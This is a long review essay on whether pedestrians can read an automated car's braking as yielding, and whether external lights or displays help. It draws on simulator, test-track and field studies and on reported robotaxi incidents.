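The ethics committees did not allow participants onto the road, so participants stepped back to mark the last moment when they would still have crossed. In the joystick trials, the car was about 7.4 seconds away on average when they stepped back, and its appearance made no significant difference. When the person in the driver's seat really drove, the average was 5.6 seconds.

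The joystick car's driverless look can't explain that difference, because people wanted the same long gaps when the car seemed to have an attentive driver. The manually driven car was also faster, at about 16 km/h instead of 12 when people stepped back. Without the control trials, this difference in speed would have been mistaken for an effect of automation, such as greater trust in human drivers.

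The experiment can't show whether people read braking, because they nearly always stepped back before the car began its final stop. It is also a weak test of how people treat driverless cars. Only nine of the 20 participants with usable answers thought the car had driven itself in at least some trials.

Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, had 43 participants cross in front of an electric van on an enclosed test track in Braunschweig. The van's driver sat behind darkened windows. The van approached at 30 km/h, began to brake 27.5 or 20 metres away, and stopped 7.5 metres short. A light band below the windscreen was off, steadily lit, or pulsing from 27.5 metres onwards to show that the van was yielding. The researchers asked participants to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was going to yield.

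The first column of figures below gives the average times that Lau and colleagues report. The other three are calculated from the intended speeds and distances, assuming a person set off at exactly the average time.

| Braking and light | After braking began | After the van passed 27.5 m | Van's distance | Van's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, light off | 3.06 s | 3.06 s | 10.1 m | 11 km/h |
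| Late, light off | 1.94 s | 2.84 s | 9.1 m | 11 km/h |
| Early, light pulsing | 1.96 s | 1.96 s | 14.5 m | 18 km/h |
| Late, light pulsing | 1.08 s | 1.98 s | 12.6 m | 19 km/h |

Lau and colleagues conclude that late braking led people to set off sooner. But they timed people from when the van began to brake, which happened 0.9 seconds later in the late trials. With the light off, people set off 1.1 seconds sooner in the late trials by that measure, but only 0.2 seconds sooner when timed from when the van reached the same point on the road.

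The trials with the light off are still good evidence that people act on braking before a real vehicle stops. On average, they set off more than a second before the van stopped. At that point its time to arrival was a little over 3 seconds, less than the 3.7 seconds it takes to walk across the 5.2-metre road at an ordinary pace. Nobody crossed in the two trials in which the van did not yield, although the researchers had warned participants to expect such trials.

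It is less clear that people were reading intent. With the light off, they set off when the van had slowed to about 11 km/h, regardless of how it had braked. They would have done the same if they had simply waited until the van was slow enough not to worry them. With the light pulsing, people set off about two seconds after the pulsing began, again regardless of how the van braked, and seven of them went before the late-braking van had slowed at all. Those trials are therefore better evidence of how people respond to the light than of how they respond to braking.

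*Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2023) used a car that actually drove itself. It approached a crosswalk on a university campus near Madrid at 30 km/h and began to brake either 40 or 20 metres before its stopping point. The 32 participants stood with their backs to the road until a researcher told them to turn round and walk towards the crosswalk.

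When the car braked gently, people entered the lane while it was further away and moving faster than when it braked hard. This is hard to explain if people only wait for a car to slow to a comfortable speed. It fits the idea that they recognised earlier that the car was yielding, though gentle braking from further away also keeps an acceptable gap open for longer. With a light strip that turned green when the car began to slow, people entered even earlier, but only when the braking was gentle.

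The teams in Braunschweig and Madrid used different scales for braking, so their results are less contradictory than they look. The braking that Lau and colleagues call early was 1.73 m/s², the same rate that Izquierdo and colleagues call aggressive. The points where braking began were 20 metres apart in Madrid and only 7.5 metres apart in Braunschweig, so the Madrid experiment had a much better chance of finding an effect.

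Neither experiment put people in the position of a pedestrian on a busy street. Both teams told participants that somebody in the vehicle would intervene in an emergency. Izquierdo and colleagues chose a single-lane road so that other vehicles would not influence the pedestrian. The car drove past without stopping only in the first trial. By the end, 24 of the 32 participants said they were more confident about meeting such a car on foot, as one would expect after four stops in a row.

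It is hard to keep other people out of a field test, and researchers tend to discard the encounters that bystanders affect. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) reports 224 encounters between 10 participants and a vehicle on a fixed track. Only 187 gave complete records of the participant's path, mainly because other pedestrians got in the way. The researchers also left out three encounters in which pedestrians and other obstacles forced the vehicle to stop. Leaving these out is reasonable in a study of one person and one vehicle, but it removes cases in which a bystander might misjudge why the vehicle had stopped.

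### Crossings filmed from the car

Recordings of ordinary driving include other traffic and real danger. Terwilliger and colleagues searched footage from about 200,000 miles of human driving in the Boston area. Software picked out likely crossings. The researchers kept those in which fewer than five people crossed together, the filmed car was the first to reach them, and it was moving before they crossed. They plotted the time to arrival in 284 of these encounters.

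In 34% of cases, the driver slowed enough for the time to arrival to rise before the pedestrian entered the car's path. Terwilliger and colleagues think this suggests that pedestrians tend to cross only when the driver gives them a growing gap. The figure doesn't support "only", since the time to arrival did not rise in the other two-thirds. But it probably understates how many drivers were braking, because the time to arrival can keep falling while a car brakes to a stop.

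It is also uncertain who was responding to whom. A pedestrian can step off the kerb well before reaching the car's path, so some drivers may have slowed because somebody was already in the road. Others may have slowed for a traffic light.

The recordings also can't replace a gap test, because they include only people who crossed. A better dataset would include everyone who stood at the kerb and looked at the car, and pair each braking car with one that held its speed from a similar distance. Companies that run driverless cars probably have such footage, since their cars film the street continuously.

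One result does resemble the speed effect from the laboratory. In the 195 crossings with a time to arrival under 20 seconds, people stepped in front of cars travelling at 20 to 30 mph with less time to spare than in front of cars travelling at 10 to 20 mph. Part of this difference may arise because braking for a pedestrian both moves a car into a slower group and lengthens its time to arrival, whatever gap the pedestrian prefers.

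### What braking leaves open

A pedestrian may notice the braking and correctly conclude that the car will stop, but still not know who it is stopping for, why, for how long, or whether its software has detected them. These questions hardly arise in a test with one car and one person, so a braking profile can pass the test easily and still mislead people on a street.

A car 30 metres from a pedestrian and travelling at 40 km/h has to brake at 2.2 m/s² to stop 2.5 metres short of them, which gives a tau-dot of −0.45. To stop 2.5 metres short of somebody standing 5 metres further along the kerb, it brakes at 1.9 m/s², and tau-dot is −0.54. Few people could see that difference. Yet in the second case the car crosses the nearer pedestrian's path at about 11 km/h, the car speed at which people in Braunschweig were stepping out.

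A single-car gap test would miss this mistake. Researchers would have to add a second pedestrian, who could be virtual, and have the car stop sometimes for the participant and sometimes for the other person. They could then measure the error by counting the participants who step out when the car is stopping for the other person. In some trials the other person should cross first and the car should move off as soon as that person is clear, because a participant who follows a few steps behind may assume the car is waiting for both of them.

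People walking together may be especially at risk. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed six hours of cleaning robots in a European airport and found that the robots could not tell which people belonged together. Driving software may be better at recognizing groups, but a car with the same weakness could let a parent cross and then set off in front of the child.

The reason for a stop is just as hard to see. Barry Brown, a human-computer interaction researcher who has spent years watching videos of self-driving cars, argues in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) that these cars tend to stop whenever something unusual happens, such as a traffic cone being slightly misplaced or a driver being slow to enter a junction. To a pedestrian, a car that has stopped because its software can't resolve a problem looks like one that is giving way.

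Researchers could test whether pedestrians read intent by changing the apparent reason for braking while keeping the car's motion the same. In half of the trials the car brakes on an empty road, and in the other half it brakes in the same way behind a line of stationary cars. People who respond only to distance and speed should step out equally often in both. If fewer step out when there is a queue, they are taking the reason for braking into account, which would be better evidence of reading intent than a single-car test can give. The queue must leave the crossing clear, or people may hold back only because there is no room to walk.

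In the best-known case, the problem was how long the car stopped. The case comes from a study by Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, who analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a family of four at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, with no marked crossing. A driverless car slowed as it approached, and the two adults waved it on. It stopped beside them anyway and stayed there for 11 seconds. When the family finally began to cross, the car started moving and they jumped back onto the sidewalk. A passenger wound down the window to apologise and shouted that the car was self-driving.

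The family read the braking correctly, since the car did slow down and stop. They then assumed, perhaps mistakenly, that a car that had waited 11 seconds would go on waiting. The video can't show what the software was doing, but it may have classified four people standing still as people who did not want to cross. In that case, the car and the family were waiting for each other, and both stopped waiting at the same moment.

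In a normal gap test the car stays where it is until the participant has crossed, so this family would have counted as slow but safe. The test lacks a trial in which the car stops, waits for an unpredictable time, and moves off again. Such a trial would also show how far back a car should stop. A car that stops 2.5 metres short, as at Leeds, and then pulls away at 1 m/s² reaches the pedestrian's path in 2.2 seconds, but crossing the 4.2-metre lane takes 3 seconds. A car starting from 4.5 metres back would need 3 seconds, so a person who stepped out just as it started would barely get clear.

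The 70 videos show that these failures happen but not how often. Enthusiasts chose what to film and upload, and the researchers looked closely at selected sequences instead of counting every encounter. The software has also changed a great deal since 2023.

### Robotaxis now in service

Newer accounts suggest that automated cars still hesitate. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, published in early 2026, Brown describes filming self-driving systems in the United States. At four-way intersections, the cars took a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they started at the same moment as another car and then stopped again, leaving the other driver unsure what they were doing. His examples involve drivers, but a pedestrian in front of such a car would face the same uncertainty with less protection. The restart trial could also test this if the car sometimes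 moved half a metre and stopped again.

Passengers make a similar complaint. Robotaxi users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that the cars were too cautious and too ready to let others go, and that this often led to hard braking. They also thought the cars were poor at understanding what pedestrians intended. However, passengers can't say how the braking looked from the kerb.

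Other reports describe the opposite tendency. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) mentions reports of Waymo cars slowing at stop signs without fully stopping, though the company says it designs them to stop completely. Such a rolling stop could easily mislead a pedestrian who takes low speed for yielding. It is the only failure here that a single-car test can catch, if in some trials the car slows down and then drives on. Giles and colleagues and Tzigieras both included such trials.

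The largest recent collection of incidents comes from a 2026 CNN investigation. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that CNN reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos of hundreds of incidents involving Waymo cars. Some people alleged that the cars had failed to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may well be true, but for this question the incidents should be compared with the number of times a pedestrian and a car had to work out who would go first, which neither CNN nor Waymo gives.

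A car can also fail to yield without the pedestrian misreading its motion. If the car never slows and the pedestrian stays on the kerb, the pedestrian has understood it correctly. This seems to be what happened to Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist who stepped into a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and waited to see whether Waymo cars would stop. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that he recorded more than a dozen that did not.

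Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* quotes Waymo as saying that its cars consider signs of what a pedestrian intends, including forward motion. Fowler stood still because he was waiting for the car to slow, and his standing still may have counted as a sign that he wasn't about to cross. A scripted car can't reveal this problem because it doesn't respond to the pedestrian. To test for it, researchers have to let the car's real planner control the approach and respond to the participant, then count how often the car and the participant wait for each other.

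Waymo also said that a car might not stop if cars beside it were not yielding. On a road with several lanes, a pedestrian may therefore see one car stop and wrongly assume that the next will too. The test would need a second lane with a car that yields in some trials and drives through in others.

In other incidents, nobody had a chance to read the car's motion, or reading it was not the problem. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Waymo recalled software after Texas officials documented at least 19 cases in which its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. The software had failed to apply a traffic rule. Experiments on how pedestrians interpret braking would not have found this fault, so the remedy is to test the software with stopped buses.

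In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child at low speed near a school in Santa Monica. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026), the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The child may therefore have barely seen the car. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported minor injuries and was still looking for the cause. A trial with a hidden pedestrian would test whether the car detects people in time and drives slowly enough near parked vehicles, but it would provide little evidence about whether pedestrians understand the car.

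A crash in Palo Alto is harder to classify. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo car that was turning right and stopped inside the crosswalk to yield to a cyclist coming from the sidewalk. The cyclist rode into its side and went to hospital. The cyclist may have expected the car to stop earlier or to keep going, or may not have been looking. The car yielded but stopped in the cyclist's path, so a test that records only whether it stopped would have counted this as a success. The trials would need to include turning cars and different stopping places.

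Crash reports are a poor measure of how often people misread a driverless car, because most mistakes probably end as the family's did, with somebody jumping back unhurt. Records of near misses would be far more useful, especially if they included the car's speed and distance when the person stepped out. Maxwell notes that a 2026 Arizona bill would have made companies report near misses to regulators, but it failed to advance.

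## Deciding whether to add lights or displays

An external display might show pedestrians what they can't tell from a car's braking on a street, such as whom the car is stopping for. It might also make gentle braking easier to notice. Researchers disagree about whether driverless cars need one.

### Two positions

Lee and colleagues (2021) and Moore and colleagues (2019) base the case for relying on motion on the observation that road users rarely signal to each other explicitly. A car that brakes well would then already communicate as most drivers do. Pedestrians also know what braking looks like, whereas they have to learn what a new light means. And a light can come on when the car isn't going to stop, whereas a car can't stop without braking. *Effects of a frontal brake light on pedestrians' willingness to cross* (Eisele and Petzoldt, 2024) adds that a message such as "I am yielding to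 you" can mislead anyone who wrongly assumes it is for them.

The main reason to add displays is that pedestrians are slow to see a car's speed change. *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians' visual time-to-collision estimation* (Wessels and Oberfeld, 2024) reports that people notice an object speeding up or slowing down only after its speed has changed by roughly 15 to 25%. The early-onset Leeds car, braking gently from 40 km/h, takes 1.7 to 2.9 seconds to lose that much speed, whereas a light could come on as soon as braking starts. The late-onset car takes only 0.7 to 1.2 seconds, so a light should help most when the braking is gentle.

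Explicit signals may also matter more than their rarity suggests. Madigan, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian interactions with automated vehicles*, note that people look for a gesture or a flash of the headlights when traffic is slow or priority is unclear. If drivers signal in one encounter out of fifty, that may be the one where the vehicle's motion was not enough to show their intent.

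### A fair comparison

A fair comparison needs trials in which the car yields and trials in which it doesn't, each run with and without the display. When the car yields, it must brake the same way in both conditions. These trials show how much time the display saves, while the non-yielding trials expose over-trust, where pedestrians rely on the display so heavily that they stop checking what the car is doing.

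The researcher should time people from the same point on the road in every trial, and should explain the display only if the public would get the same explanation. Some trials should show a car with its display off, because people who know about the light may infer something when it isn't lit. Hardly any of the experiments below include all of this.

### Displays on cars that yield

*Learning to interpret novel eHMI* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2022) compared identical braking with and without a light signal. Forty people in the Leeds simulator walked across a 3.5-metre lane between two cars travelling at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with a gap of 2 to 5 seconds. In half of the trials, the second car began to brake 38.5 metres away and stopped 2.5 metres short. In half of those, it also gave a signal. Without explaining the signals, the researchers showed twenty people flashing headlights, which British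 drivers often use to let others go, and the other twenty a new signal, a slowly pulsing band of cyan light around the windscreen.

On average, people set off 1.1 seconds sooner with the headlights and 0.2 seconds sooner with the band. The headlights helped most at short gaps. With a 2-second gap at 25 mph, people in the first block of trials set off 1.25 seconds after the gap opened if the headlights flashed, and 3.77 seconds after if they didn't. Judging by the programmed braking, when people set off the car was about 15 metres away and doing 23 km/h with the flash, and about 4 metres away and doing 8 km/h without it.

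The headlights made little difference at the longest gaps, partly because of the experiment's design. The second car was still more than 38.5 metres away when those gaps opened, so people could cross before it braked or flashed its headlights.

The headlights were easier to see than the band, but that explains only part of their advantage. Participants asked to press a button when they saw the signal reacted to the headlights when the car was 31.3 metres away and to the band at 27.8 metres. A braking car covers that difference in about 0.3 seconds, but the two signals' effects on crossing differed by 0.9 seconds. Familiarity probably accounts for much of the rest. The band had no effect until participants had completed a block of trials that displayed it 12 times, and somebody who meets such a car once a week would take about three months to see it that often.

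No car that held its speed showed a signal in this experiment. The results therefore show how much time a display can save if it is always right, but not whether pedestrians would trust it too much.

Road markings can make a display unnecessary. Madigan and colleagues put 38 people at a simulated crossroads. A car stopped at the junction and, if it was yielding, crept forward for four seconds before stopping again. In half of the yielding trials, the cyan band came on as the car began to creep. People set off 0.6 seconds sooner with the band, but the benefit was significant only when there was no zebra crossing. People crossed almost three seconds sooner when there was a zebra crossing. Of the 31 people interviewed afterwards, 12 said the band had influenced them and 10 had no idea what it meant.

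Findings differ on which braking style benefits most from a display. In *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, Tian, Luo and Tan had 23 people watch simulated videos of three braking styles and swipe on a tablet to show how willing they were to cross. Aggressive braking made people less willing, and a text display partly offset this. The display had a larger effect when the car's motion was ambiguous. But in a 2020 test-track study by Dey and colleagues, summarised by Lee and colleagues, a display helped with gentle and early braking and had no effect with aggressive braking. In the field experiment near Madrid, a display helped only with gentle braking.

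The difference may arise because people detect a real car's braking much better than a filmed one's. A display may therefore add little when a real car brakes hard on a track, but it still helps when people watch the car on a screen. The results from real cars deserve more weight here, and they fit the prediction based on eyesight.

A display can make people feel safer without changing when they cross. In *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026), 40 people wearing headsets encountered yielding driverless cars as pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, with and without a blinking light band on the car. With the band, people felt safer (1.62 against 0.64 on a scale from −3 to 3), trusted the cars more and found the task less demanding. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner with the band and cyclists 1.4 seconds later, but it had no significant effect on when pedestrians stepped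 into the street.

The result for pedestrians is not strong evidence against displays. The band did not blink until the car had stopped, and participants complained that this was too late. The yielding car was also not due until at least 18 seconds into the scene, but in two of the three traffic settings the average pedestrian entered the street after 13 or 14 seconds. If both times are measured from the start of the scene, many people took an earlier gap. The ratings have a weakness too, because participants were told in the instructions before each scene whether the cars would communicate with them, and hearing that they would may have been enough to please them.

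### A display that comes on only when needed

A display could also stay dark unless the car and the pedestrian seem to have misunderstood each other. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, built one that estimates from speeds, distances and arrival times how strongly each party is inclined to go first. They calibrated it on 275 encounters filmed by drones at real intersections. If *p* is the pedestrian's inclination and *c* is the car's, both between 0 and 1, their agreement is

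agreement = c × (1 − p) + p × (1 − c)

If the pedestrian is at 0.95 and the car at 0.05, agreement is 0.905, above the threshold of 0.9, and the display stays dark. If both hold back at 0.2, agreement is 0.32 and the display shows "WALK" or "DON'T WALK", depending on what the car will do.

Thirty-two people tried it in a headset. The yielding car approached at 25 km/h, began to brake 15 metres away and stopped 2.5 metres short, about six seconds after it appeared. Without a display, people started to cross 6.9 seconds after first looking at the car, so on average they waited until it had stopped. They started after 5.4 seconds with a display that always came on when the car was 25 metres away, and after 4.8 seconds with the selective display.

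The 0.6-second difference between the two displays could easily be chance, because individual times varied by about two seconds. The selective display also came on in every yielding trial, so only its timing differed. The attention ratings are a better argument for the selective display. A second car, with a human driver, was approaching in the other lane, and people rated their attention to their surroundings at 7.3 out of 10 without a display, 6.3 with the display that always came on at 25 metres, and 7.0 with the selective one.

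### When the light comes on and the car doesn't stop

*Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a car brakes for something other than the pedestrian. Thirty people wearing headsets could cross between two cars travelling 3 seconds apart at 30 mph. Other cars were queuing at a red light further along the road. In 80% of trials, the second car braked at 2.43 m/s² and stopped 3 metres short of the pedestrian. In the other 20%, it braked at 1.52 m/s² to join the queue and passed the pedestrian at about 27 km/h.

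Both kinds of braking began at the same place, but the initial tau-dot was −0.46 for the yielding car and −0.66 for the one joining the queue, on opposite sides of the critical value of −0.5. The signals, the same headlights and cyan band as in the 2022 study, came on whenever the car braked, so they did not show whom it was braking for.

The table gives the share of trials in which people started crossing while the car was between 39 and 6 metres away, when its intention was hardest to judge.

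| Signal | Car yielding | Car joining the queue | Difference | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 10 points | 2 |
| Cyan band | 21% | 7% | 14 points | 1 |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% | 17 points | 11 |

Even without a signal, people started crossing about twice as often in front of the yielding car as in front of one that didn't yield. They were using its motion, though perhaps only because the slower car looked less dangerous.

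The headlights made people more likely to cross both when the car was yielding and when it wasn't. They also produced the largest difference in crossing between yielding and non-yielding trials, which seemed a sensible way to compare planners. But d′, which measures how well people tell the two kinds of car apart, rose only from 0.42 to 0.54. The headlights mainly made people bolder, and the car hit them in 6% of the queue trials with headlights, compared with 1% without a signal. A display should therefore have to meet a separate limit on how many people step out in front of a car that isn't yielding.

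The exact collision rate is uncertain because five people accounted for all 14 collisions, and the analysis leaves out another participant whom the car hit in 17 of 18 queue trials. People also learned, since 13 of the 14 collisions happened in the first two of the three blocks. As the headlight trials went on, they waited longer even when the car was yielding, so the false signals reduced the time that the true ones saved.

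A display that rarely gives false signals can still mislead pedestrians, because people who have never seen it fail have little reason to check whether the car is slowing down. In a 2020 simulator study by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, described by Lee and colleagues (2022), people first saw a display work properly many times. When it then came on but the car didn't slow down, about 35% of them walked into the road.

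### Showing that the car will not yield

Motion is a poor way to show that a slow car will keep going, because people tend to assume that it is stopping.

One solution is a brake light on the front of the car, which goes dark when the car isn't braking. It shows only that the car is slowing, not that it will yield. Eisele and Petzoldt tested this light online by showing 29 people videos of cars with it and 19 people videos of the same cars without it. The videos stopped when the car was between 45 and 1.5 metres away, and viewers rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 10. Averaged over the conditions, the light raised ratings by about 1.2 points when the car was braking. When the car held its speed and the light stayed dark, people who knew about the light gave ratings about 0.6 points lower than people who didn't.

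This is a better pattern than the headlights produced, because the light moved people in the right direction both times. The effect of the dark light is less certain than that of the lit one, because its p-value was 0.045 and the analysis appears to treat each person's two ratings of a video as coming from two people, which makes a p-value too small. Every braking car in the study was stopping for the viewer, but on a street the light would also come on when cars braked for queues and speed bumps. Lee and colleagues' 2024 results suggest that some people would step out when it did.

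A front brake light may also affect how people read cars without one. Eisele and Petzoldt cite a 2018 experiment in which only some cars had the light. People took longer to notice the cars without it braking than when no car had it, perhaps because they were waiting for the light.

The alternative is an explicit message that the car will not stop. Dey, Habibovic and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Need for Explicit Communication of Non-Yielding Intent through eHMIs*, compared displays that showed this explicitly with displays that showed it implicitly. Participants made better decisions with either type than with no display. Neither type led to significantly better decisions than the other, but 25 participants are too few to show that the two work equally well. Participants tended to prefer an explicit message at all times, as long as it looked very different from the yielding one.

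In Sun and colleagues' trials where the car did not yield, pedestrians began to stop 3.0 seconds after first looking at the car when it had no display. The time was almost the same, 2.96 seconds, with a display that always came on at 25 metres, but fell to 2.2 seconds with a selective display. The selective display came on in only 17 of the 32 trials, which suggests that the pedestrian was already giving way in the other 15.

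If a yielding light breaks, pedestrians wait longer than necessary, but if a "don't walk" sign breaks, people who have come to rely on it may take the dark panel as permission to cross. A message that the car won't yield is therefore worth considering only where tests show that people misread the car without it. Slow cars moving at constant speed are the obvious case to test.

### Acceleration

A car that is speeding up is harder still to read. People largely ignore acceleration and judge arrival as if the car would keep its present speed. Wessels and Oberfeld give the size of the resulting error:

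judged time = true time + a × (true time)² / 2v

Here a is the acceleration and v is the speed at the moment of judging. For a car that will arrive in 5 seconds, travelling at 20.8 km/h and accelerating at 2 m/s², the rule predicts that people will overestimate the arrival time by 4.3 seconds. At 50.8 km/h, the predicted overestimate is 1.8 seconds.

The error matters most when a waiting car pulls away. A car that starts 4.5 metres from the pedestrian's path and accelerates at 1 m/s² is 4 metres away after one second and moving at 1 m/s. It seems to be 4 seconds away, but it will arrive in 2 because it is still accelerating.

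Wessels and Oberfeld tested whether a light could correct this. Twenty-six people in headsets watched a car for three seconds. It either held its speed or accelerated for the last 1.5 seconds. The car then vanished, and they pulled a trigger when they thought it would have reached them. Without a light, they estimated about the same arrival time for an accelerating car as for a steady one that had the same distance and speed when it vanished. When a light band came on during acceleration, their estimates became shorter and most of the error disappeared.

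The researchers had told participants what the light meant and did not ask them to decide whether to cross. Still, the result is encouraging because other remedies look worse. In the researchers' earlier experiments, feedback after each trial did not teach people to take acceleration into account. The sound of a combustion engine helped, but the sound of an electric car helped less. That is a disadvantage for robotaxis such as Waymo's. *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a Waymo filing with California's public utilities regulator, describes both of the company's vehicle models as all-electric.

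The light in this experiment was a cyan band around the windscreen, based on the same European design that the Leeds researchers used to show that a car was yielding. A pedestrian who had learned the Leeds meaning would take the band as a sign to cross just as the car was speeding up. Developers would have to agree on one meaning before either signal could be safe on the road.

### Signals already in use

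Waymo has tried using displays as well as braking to communicate with pedestrians. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two messages that the company announced in 2023 for the roof dome of its Jaguar I-Pace cars. Moving grey and white rectangles showed pedestrians that the car was yielding to them, and a yellow figure showed other road users that somebody was crossing, which explained the stop.

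Flashing the headlights was the signal that worked fastest at Leeds, but British guidance discourages using it to give way. Rule 110 of the UK Highway Code, as Lee and colleagues quote it in their 2022 paper, tells drivers to flash their headlights only to let others know that they are there. Pedestrians understood the signal at once because many drivers use it to give way anyway. A developer who follows the rule has to use a less familiar signal and accept that people will need time to learn it.

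### Fixing the braking first

The evidence favours treating a display as a repair for a specific failure. A display added too early can hide poor braking, and it creates the risk of over-trust even in encounters where motion would have been enough. A developer could proceed in this order:

1. Choose the braking with matched trials and no display, making it early and strong enough for people to notice.
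2. Retest that braking in the harder situations from the street, such as a second pedestrian, a queue ahead and a car that waits and then pulls away. Record which mistakes remain.
3. Work out what information the pedestrian lacked in each case. If people missed the braking, try a front brake light. If they misjudged a car pulling away, try a light that comes on just before it moves. If they mistook whom the car was stopping for, a brake light won't help, and a more specific message will help only if the software reliably knows the answer.
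4. Test the signal with the braking unchanged, on people who have had no more explanation than the public will get. Include cars that show the signal and don't yield, in a simulator only, and introduce some of them after a long run of correct signals, when over-trust is likely to be greatest.
5. Keep the signal only if it corrects the mistake and the number of people who step out wrongly stays below a limit set in advance. The test has to be large, because even if none of 100 people steps out in front of a car showing a false signal, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.
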